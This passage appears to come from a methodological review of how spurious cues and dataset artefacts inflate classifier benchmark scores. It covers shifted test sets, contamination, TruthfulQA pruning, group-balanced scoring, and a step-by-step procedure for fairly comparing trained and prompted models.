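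Unlike an artefact, a convention can be written into the prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this with 65 sentences stating conventions, and Jev's score rose by 2.5 points. Questions that a search program optimised using 500 labelled examples added 14.4 points. Conventions that can be stated in a sentence therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gain from the labelled examples. The rest could include artefacts, but the experiment can't show this because every test set was matched.

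A classifier can also learn from its training labels how common each class is. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on essay scoring, with and without fine-tuning. Accuracy was similar, but F1 was much lower without fine-tuning, because the untuned model gave most essays one of a few common grades.

### The comparison on shifted test sets

If a trained classifier's lead comes from cues in its own dataset, it should shrink or disappear on data from elsewhere. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that its three best zero-shot systems averaged about one point below encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test items, though the uncertainty allows a gap of 4 to 5 points. The same systems were clearly better than an encoder fine-tuned on a different emotion dataset. They also beat the strongest public emotion model, used without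 further training, by about six points.

Hate-speech detection shows a similar pattern. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, zero-shot prompting and a checklist method. It trains models on each of three datasets and tests them on the other two and on two collections reserved for testing. In the checklist method, a language model answers ten yes/no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group. A small decision tree trained on labelled data then turns the answers into a verdict.

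Fine-tuning usually gave the best results within a dataset, but the checklist method generalised better across datasets. Its decision tree receives only ten yes/no answers, so it can't learn a dataset's vocabulary or formatting directly. However, the datasets define hate speech differently. A model that has correctly learned one definition will score lower under another, and that drop isn't evidence that it relied on artefacts.

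In fake-news detection, *PCoT* (2025) compares prompted models with a large BERT trained on about 40,000 texts from three corpora, including ISOT. The test texts date from 2024 onwards, after the language models' training data ended. BERT had an F1 of 0.485, while the scores of five prompted models ranged from 0.649 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.808 for GPT-4o mini.

Cues may explain only part of that large difference. The new texts cover other subjects, including pro-Kremlin disinformation, and the search for good BERT settings was limited. A badly placed cutoff can also lower F1, as it did for DistilBERT on ISOT. The experiment compares the models only on the new texts, so it doesn't show how much lower BERT scored on them than on familiar data.

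Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) reports that detectors trained on celebrity news from GossipCop performed noticeably worse on two other news collections, while language models prompted with a few examples were more robust. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, concludes that zero-shot prompting is preferable to fine-tuning on data from the wrong domain.

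### Cases where training still helps

Comparing a small encoder with a much larger language model mixes the effect of training with the effects of size and pretraining. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) avoids this by testing the same two language models before and after fine-tuning. The table shows their accuracy on familiar data, Banking77 (customer questions to a bank, with many possible labels) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

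| Test set | Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 73.3% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Banking77 | 18.4% | 19.2% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| MMLU | 43.4% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Fine-tuning helped the smaller model more on familiar data than on either new domain, but it didn't reduce accuracy on the new domains. Averaged over all the shifts in the study, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 64.2%, and the larger model's stayed at about 80%. The training method penalised moving too far from the original model, which may have limited what the models could learn from the training set. Even with that caveat, fine-tuning in this study did not have to make a model worse on unfamiliar data.

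Sometimes the prompted model can't do the task. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) studies deciding which entry in a reference work a name refers to. Small prompted models performed very poorly on new domains, and only training made them usable.

*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models recognise Turkish expressions like "take a walk", in which the verb carries little of the meaning. Zero-shot models rejected most of the negative examples but missed most of the real expressions, and Llama 3.1 8B missed all of them. Trained versions of a Turkish BERT found 67% to 80% of the real expressions and still did well on the negatives. The test needed negative examples because a classifier that labelled everything positive would otherwise have looked perfect.

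These studies make it likely that matched test sets often overstate the advantage of trained classifiers. They don't give a general figure for the effect of artefacts, because a new dataset also differs in other ways. The fall in a trained classifier's score on a new dataset is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what the artefacts contributed.

### Cues in the prompt's examples

Many researchers put a few labelled examples in the prompt, often from the benchmark's own training set, and these examples can contain the benchmark's cues. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this using prompts with four examples, without changing the models' weights. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then added the same text to test items with the other label.

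All six models lost accuracy. The largest, OPT-13B, fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on the film-review dataset SST-2 when the cue was the sentence. On another set of film reviews, GPT2-large fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below chance, when the cue was the word alone. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points when the added text appeared only in the prompt and by less than 4 when it appeared only in the test items, so the text was not confusing in itself.

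In prompts with eight examples, a cue in just one example lowered performance more than a cue in four. Writing style also worked as a cue, so a researcher could create the problem by accident, without planting a sentence, by choosing positive reviews from one source and negative ones from another.

The results of Tang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on such cues. GPT2-base lost little accuracy when the cue was a word, but it was already performing at about chance level, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the four OPT models, the largest lost the most accuracy when the cue was a word. When the cue was a sentence, their average losses on three sentiment datasets were 30, 34, 31 and 33 points in order of model size, with no clear trend. All of these models are several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

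The choice of examples in the prompt can cause other biases. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists word overlap between premise and hypothesis, the position of a piece of text, and the frequency of each label. For instance, if most of the examples have the answer "A", a model is more likely to answer "A".

Balancing the examples is the obvious precaution, but changes to training may also help. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers specifically to classify from examples in their input. Conventional training left the models susceptible to spurious features. A modified procedure produced a model that matched, and sometimes outperformed, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which focuses on the group with the highest loss.

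Using labels to improve a prompt raises the same concern. Šuppa and Kopčan optimised their questions by trying many wordings on labelled data, then combined the answers with a logistic regression. A search like this could also find a question about a cue that predicts the label. The resulting system loses the zero-shot model's protection, even though its language model is unchanged.

### Test items seen in pretraining

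The comparison can also be unfair to the trained classifier, because the language model's pretraining text may include published benchmarks, with their test items and answers. A classifier trained only on the benchmark's training set has no such advantage, although the pretraining text of encoders such as BERT could also include some of the benchmark's texts.

Testing on newer data removes the advantage, but the newer data may also be harder or easier. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested five language models on 24 established datasets and on eight that appeared after the models' training data ended. As a control for difficulty, it also tested TabPFN-3 Plus, a model for tables that received 16 labelled examples from each dataset. TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.772 on the established datasets and 0.695 on the new ones, and the language models' scores fell broadly in line with this. The paper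 therefore attributes the drop to harder datasets rather than to the loss of an advantage from memorised data.

This calculation can be written as

exposure effect ≈ (prompted model, old − new) − (control, old − new)

where "old" and "new" are the scores on the two groups of datasets. It assumes that the control finds the new data harder to the same degree. A classifier trained on an old dataset and then tested on a new one would be a poor control, because it would also lose its cues. Its larger drop could hide the prompted model's loss. TabPFN avoids this by getting new examples for every dataset. The evidence comes from tables, though, and a model may remember a well-known film review more easily than a row of numbers.

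Xiao and Cheng found that contamination rarely changes how language models rank against each other, but those models had all had similar opportunities to see the test items. The same may not hold when a prompted model is compared with a classifier trained from scratch, because the prompted model may be the only one that had that opportunity.

### Word patterns in benchmarks for language models

Many benchmarks for language models have no training set, but they can still contain cues to the right answer. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, logic and moral judgement. They divided each benchmark into training, validation and test parts and trained logistic regressions to predict the right answer from simple features of the question. Most of the features were single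 words and pairs of adjacent words, and one set measured readability and variety of vocabulary.

Because the benchmarks have different numbers of possible answers, they measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the classifier's accuracy and Pₑ the accuracy expected by chance. With two equally likely answers, an accuracy of 80% gives κ = 0.6. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, κ was above 0.2, their threshold for a small but detectable agreement. It was above 0.6 for a benchmark on corporate lobbying and for SpaceNLI, which tests spatial inference.

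This shows that the cues exist, but the logistic regressions needed labelled items from the benchmark to find them. A prompted model would have to learn the same associations elsewhere, such as from contamination, fine-tuning on similar tasks or general patterns in language. To see whether models used these associations, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 language models on test items the simple classifier got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong.

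Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the items that the classifier had predicted. After correction for testing eleven model families, the p-values for these four were between 0.059 and 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was weaker evidence for two other families and almost none for the remaining five. However, the study had 18 models from OpenAI and only two from most of the others, so it could easily have missed an effect in the smaller groups.

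Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive because the predictable items might just be easier. They doubt this explanation because only some families showed the pattern, but that argument is weak because the amounts of data were so unequal. Language models also did not score noticeably better on benchmarks with stronger word patterns. Changing the words while keeping the answer the same would be a more direct test.

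### Pruning a truthfulness benchmark

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* measured how well six surface features distinguish correct from incorrect answers without using the question. The features are the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, the average word length and the variety of vocabulary.

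A logistic regression on these features was 68.9% accurate, with an AUC of 0.715. Negation contributed most. "Nothing", for example, occurs in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The pattern is partly legitimate, because "nothing happens" is often the right reply to a question about a superstition. But a model could also learn to favour negative answers without learning anything about the subject.

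The paper's cleaning method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern:

1. Fit the logistic regression to the six features of all remaining answers.
2. For each pair, calculate the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer on every feature, in standard deviations. If the difference goes in the same direction as the dataset's average difference, multiply its size by the size of the feature's weight. Otherwise count it as zero. The sum over the six features is the pair's score.
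3. Delete the pair with the highest score and repeat from the first step until the AUC is no higher than 0.53.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without raising the AUC above 0.53.

The method first deleted 403 pairs and then restored 89, which left 476 of the original 790. On these pairs, the six features had an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. All 37 subject categories remained, but some lost a larger share of their pairs than others. The method kept one of the ten pairs on politics and all six on misinformation. The pruned benchmark therefore covers a somewhat different mix of subjects from the original.

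The ranking of 14 open-weight models changed little. Its correlation with the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Deleting the same number of pairs at random gave an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of the random subsets fell below 0.915. There is no clear evidence, then, that the leakage distorted the order of these models, but a rank correlation can't show whether their scores were too high.

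The paper has stronger evidence that trained classifiers exploit the cues. It describes 131 new questions that reverse the surface pattern, so the false answers contain the negations and hedges and the true ones are short positive statements. Nine classifiers, each a logistic regression on the internal representations of a language model or encoder, were trained on TruthfulQA's answers and then had to choose between the true and false answers to the new questions. The table shows results for five of them. Guessing would give 50%.

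| Model supplying the representations | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the 476 pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better when trained on the pruned pairs than on the full set. Training on random subsets brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come from having fewer pairs. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers. The reversed answers are sometimes awkward because a false claim had to contain at least two negations, and the awkwardness may have lowered all the scores.

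Unlike prompted models, these classifiers learned from TruthfulQA's labels. Prompted models could still exploit the leakage if they already favoured negative or cautious answers. Giving them the reversed questions would test whether they do.

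## Scores, weights and a procedure for fair comparison

New splits, edits and filters change the test items. If researchers know the cue and can tell which items contain it, they can keep the test set and change how they calculate the score. This needs no new texts, but the score then depends heavily on the few items where the cue points to the wrong label.

### Scoring the groups separately

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is a combination of label and cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes it as a guide to performance when the test data are heavily skewed toward the hardest group. It suits uses in which failure on any group is unacceptable, such as a toxicity filter that must work equally well for comments about every religion. For most other uses it is too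 pessimistic, because it ignores every group but one.

A milder option is to give aligned and conflict items equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced score = ½ × (accuracy on aligned items + accuracy on conflict items)

With two equally common labels, the balanced score estimates accuracy on data where the cue and label are independent. The inflation is the ordinary accuracy minus this score. With more labels or cues, researchers can instead average the accuracies of all the groups, so that every label counts equally with every value of the cue.

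Both scores are less precise than ordinary accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). In a test of 1,000 items with 200 conflict items, an accuracy of 72% on the conflict items has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points. If the accuracy on the other 800 items is 84%, the standard error is 1.7 points for the balanced score and 1.2 for ordinary accuracy. Measuring the difference between two models that both score around 72%, with a 95% margin of 5 points, takes about 620 conflict items, or fewer if the models tend to make the same errors.

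Even large datasets can have small groups. In the division of MultiNLI that Sagawa and colleagues used, the smallest test group is entailed pairs with a negation word. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports 886 of these pairs, compared with 40,496 entailed pairs without a negation word. A group of 886 is large enough to confirm the 11.7-point improvement in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported, but too small to confirm a difference of one or two points.

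Ravuru and Srivastava used MultiNLI's much smaller development set, where the hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 items. Three methods of reducing RoBERTa's reliance on cues tied at 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 of the 87 items right. RoBERTa with standard training averaged 62, so the apparent gain of almost 6 points comes from five items.

Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also biases the result downward. If a model is equally accurate on six groups and each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, the lowest score is about 4 points too low on average. The bias is smaller for a model with one clearly weak group, so the comparison is unfair to models whose accuracy is similar across groups.

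Worst-group accuracy is also a lower limit on accuracy only while the items within each group stay the same. In image experiments, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the make-up of the minority groups. One method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than competing methods on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% after the change.

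### Weighting items by difficulty

Without a list of cues there are no groups to score. Mishra and Arunkumar instead weight each test item by how easily simple models solve it. They estimate an item's bias, B, in two ways:

- They adapt AFLite's predictability score to the test set. B is the share of right answers an item gets from two simple classifiers, which use RoBERTa's vectors and train on other test items.
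- They train four simple classifiers, including naive Bayes, on the ordinary training set. B is the share of the four that label the test item correctly.

The weight W can be 1/B, so that an item solved half the time counts twice as much as one that is always solved. Alternatively, they sort the items by B into groups of equal size and give harder groups larger weights. On their linear scale, the weights for seven groups would run from 1 to 7. The score is

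score = 100 × Σ K·W / Σ d·W

where K is a reward d if the model's answer is right and a penalty e if it is wrong. Their main results use d = 1 and e = −1.

They trained ten models on SST-2, a set of short film reviews by experts, and scored them on both SST-2 and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Three models added up word counts or word vectors, four were older neural networks, and three were versions of BERT and RoBERTa. With seven groups and the first estimate of bias, eight of the ten changed rank on IMDb. The table gives the ranks of five of them.

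| Model | Accuracy | Seven groups, first estimate | Seven groups, second estimate | Weight 1/B, either estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| BERT-large | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT-base | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolutional network (word2vec) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| LSTM (GloVe) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With weights of 1/B (last column), all ten models ranked the same on IMDb as they did under ordinary accuracy. On SST-2, these weights reordered only the four weakest models. This undermines the headline result, because the evidence that accuracy ranks these models wrongly depends on how the evaluator turns bias into weights.

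A constant penalty lowers scores but can't change the order of the models. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of −1, the score is 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the weighted accuracy as a fraction, so the score rises whenever A does. A model with 80% accuracy would score 60 even if every item had the same weight. Mishra and Arunkumar report scores 11% to 63% lower than accuracy and describe this as correcting inflation, but the penalty causes some of the reduction.

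B is also an imperfect measure of bias. Naive Bayes can easily classify a review that calls a film "awful" several times, even if the review contains no artefact. An item that is hard for every simple model may depend on irony, or it may just have the wrong label. If all four classifiers get it wrong, B is zero and 1/B is undefined. The first estimate also relies on RoBERTa's vectors, and RoBERTa-large's score fell further under it than any other model's. This resembles the penalty that adversarial filtering imposes on the model used as the filter, though one comparison can't establish that the cause is the same.

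When the cue is known, the effect of a weight is easier to interpret. If a share *a* of the items are aligned and each conflict item counts *w* times, the score is what the model would get on a test set with an aligned share of

a / (a + w(1 − a))

At a = 0.8, a weight of 4 gives a share of 0.5, which produces the balanced score. Choosing a weight therefore means assuming something about the conditions of use. The choice can also change which model scores higher. Model S, which relies heavily on the cue, scores higher than model D at a = 0.8, but D scores higher if each conflict item counts as little as 1.08 times as much as an aligned one.

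Mishra and Arunkumar want users to set the weights to suit their application, and built a tool for this. The 32 industry experts who tried it estimated that it would reduce their development and testing effort by 41% on average. A company choosing a model for its own use can reasonably customise the weights, but in a published comparison, customised weights are convincing only if the researchers fixed them before seeing the results.

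### What a model learned and what it can learn

All these scores measure what each model learned from the flawed training data, which matters to someone who will use the trained models as they are. A researcher comparing architectures may instead want to know how well each one can learn the task. Measuring that requires removing the cue from the training data too.

The two rankings can differ. Suppose S scores 86% and D 80% after both are retrained on data in which the cue and label are independent. S would be the better learner, although it was the worse model after training on the original data. A company that could afford clean training data should choose S's architecture.

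Ravuru and Srivastava's results for CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, are a real example. They trained BERT and RoBERTa in the standard way, then retrained them on data rebalanced with ten automatically discovered patterns, most of which involve mentions of identity groups. For each pattern, they drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, both with and without the pattern. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

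| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 0.7 |
| Final layer retrained on rebalanced data | 70.7% ± 2.8 | 72.1% ± 0.3 |
| Whole model retrained on rebalanced data | 65.6% ± 0.5 | 71.8% ± 1.7 |

BERT leads by 3.3 points after standard training. After the final layer is retrained, the two models score about the same. After the whole model is retrained, RoBERTa leads by 6.2 points. Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that BERT was better for this task.

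This is an imperfect test of the second question, because both models had already learned from the unbalanced data. The retraining method itself can also fail. On MultiNLI, retraining only the final layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, a drop surely due more to the method than to any inability of BERT to learn inference.

Deleting items to remove a cue also shrinks the training set. If 8,000 of 10,000 training items are aligned, a balanced set can contain only 4,000 items, 2,000 aligned and 2,000 not. The models should then also be trained on a random sample of 4,000 items from the original set, where the cue is still present. Otherwise a model that needs a lot of data will appear to have depended on the cue.

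### The steps of a fair comparison

The following procedure combines these scores with the checks and test sets from earlier sections.

1. State the use. Describe the texts the models will classify and estimate how often each cue will point to the right label, or say that nobody knows. Decide whether the comparison is about trained models or about architectures.
2. List the suspected cues. Start from how the makers of the dataset found, wrote, labelled and processed the texts. Have someone who knows the task separate legitimate evidence from artefacts.
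3. Run cheap baselines, including a constant label, a word-count model, a partial-input model and a search for duplicates.
4. Fix the shifted test sets, the groups and any weights before seeing results. Check that there are enough conflict items to detect a difference that would matter.
5. Tune all the models alike, without using the shifted test sets.
6. Train each model with several random seeds.
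7. Report the group scores beside the headline score, with margins of error.
8. Declare a winner only if the order holds on the headline score and on every shifted test set relevant to the stated use. Otherwise, say under which conditions each model is better.

Much of this is standard advice. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, offer one checklist for benchmark makers and another for users. Makers should provide baselines that could reveal artefacts. Users should run at least one significance test, disclose whether they trained on the benchmark or used it during development, and release the model's raw output. Raw output is especially useful because other researchers can use it to calculate group scores for a cue that nobody suspected at the time. Many researchers don't follow such advice. Gevers and colleagues cite a survey of 212 papers on language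 models in which only 20.7% controlled sufficiently for differences in prompts and other settings.

Equal tuning in step 5 means searching equally thoroughly for each method's best settings, which may differ between methods. For example, the improvement that Sagawa and colleagues reported depended on early stopping. When they trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, their method had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as standard training (66.4% and 65.7%). A comparison that fixed the length of training in advance could have shown either an improvement or almost no difference, depending on the length chosen.

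Lones advises against copying a competing model's score from an earlier paper, because the earlier work may have involved less tuning or a different partition of the data. He recommends implementing every model afresh and optimising each to the same degree. This matters for methods meant to handle data that differs from the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all of them.

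Group scores need more training runs than headline scores because they can vary much more between runs. Ravuru and Srivastava tested SCER, a method that discourages reliance on a cue during training. Over three runs with BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points on MultiNLI's ordinary development items and 17 points on the HANS conflict items that test the lexical-overlap rule. The three-run average on those HANS items therefore has a standard error of about 10 points.

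Comparing many models also raises the risk of false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would differ significantly even if all ten models were equally good. Lones suggests correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which would lower the threshold to about 0.1%.

The last step could make it almost impossible to declare a winner, because someone can always add a test set on which the models rank differently. Stating the intended use first limits which test sets are relevant. A model for sorting English news articles doesn't have to win on transcribed speech, but it should win on articles from publishers that are missing from the training data.

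### A report on models S and D

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 test items, 800 of them aligned. The report on S and D would include these scores, with 95% margins of error for the sampling of test items.

| Score | Model S | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | 82.4% ± 2.4 | 81.6% ± 2.4 |
| Aligned items (800) | 98.0% ± 1.0 | 84.0% ± 2.5 |
| Conflict items (200) | 20.0% ± 5.5 | 72.0% ± 6.2 |
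| Balanced score | 59.0% ± 2.8 | 78.0% ± 3.4 |

S would rank first on a leaderboard. The full report would show no clear difference between the models on data like the benchmark's, but would also show that D is much better where the cue is uninformative, so neither is the overall winner.

The report should also give the crossing point, which is the share of aligned items at which the two models score equally. The estimate is 79%, but with only 200 conflict items, and assuming the two models' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 83%. A user who expects 80% aligned items therefore needs a larger test to choose between the models.

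These margins don't include variation between training runs. If S's accuracy on conflict items ranged from 5% to 60% over ten runs, the report should include that range too, because the 20% figure would describe only one version of S.

### Choosing settings when the test data are shifted

Tuning requires a validation set, and researchers disagree about where it should come from. The choice is important enough that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method for handling shifted data incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model.

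*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, lists three options for validation data: held-out items from the training sources, a training source left out for the purpose, or the test source itself. The last option, called oracle selection, leaks information and makes the results too optimistic, according to the paper.

The leak can be large when the test set is small. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all 72% accurate on conflict items and keeps the one with the best score on 200 such items. If the settings' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 78%, compared with about 76% for five settings. In practice the errors overlap and the gain is smaller, but a model with more settings to try still gets an unfair advantage.

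Validating on matched data avoids this leak but may select a model that relies on the cue. When Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT on CivilComments, its matched and shifted scores usually peaked after different numbers of passes through the training data. They conclude that matched validation is a poor guide both to when to stop training and to which model to keep. They recommend tracking several metrics, rejecting earlier advice to simplify development by following only one.

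Evidence from other kinds of data partly supports them. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches for the best training settings, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. But some of the differences were within noise, and in one search the validation choice still had the highest average over three shifted sets. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that the apparent value of larger models differed more between matched and shifted scores as the training set grew. In its experiments, this difference began to matter for model selection at around a million training examples.

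By contrast, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes and found that matched validation was usually a better guide for choosing models than validation on a single combination left out of training. That single combination may have been too narrow a sample of the new ones. Even with matched validation, the accuracy of the chosen models differed from that of oracle selection by 9.26% on average.

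These results are compatible if the best validation set depends on the shift. Because matched and shifted accuracy don't always rise together, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concludes that no validation set from a different distribution is reliable in general. That includes a shifted validation set if its shift differs from the one in use.

Where there is enough data, the best compromise is to choose settings on one shifted source and run the final test on another. For news articles, this requires separate groups of publishers for training, choosing settings and final testing. If the eventual users will have no labelled data from new sources, settings should be chosen without such data too, using matched validation or sources left out of training. The result will then include any loss in performance from choosing the wrong settings, which those users would also experience.

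Whichever rule researchers use to choose a model's settings, they have to apply it to every model they compare. For methods designed to protect the worst group, they often choose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires validation items with the cue marked. If they choose the standard model's settings by average accuracy instead, the new method benefits from extra information as well as from any real improvement. Researchers can check for this by selecting all the models first by average accuracy and then by worst-group accuracy. If the models' ranking changes, the comparison doesn't establish a winner.
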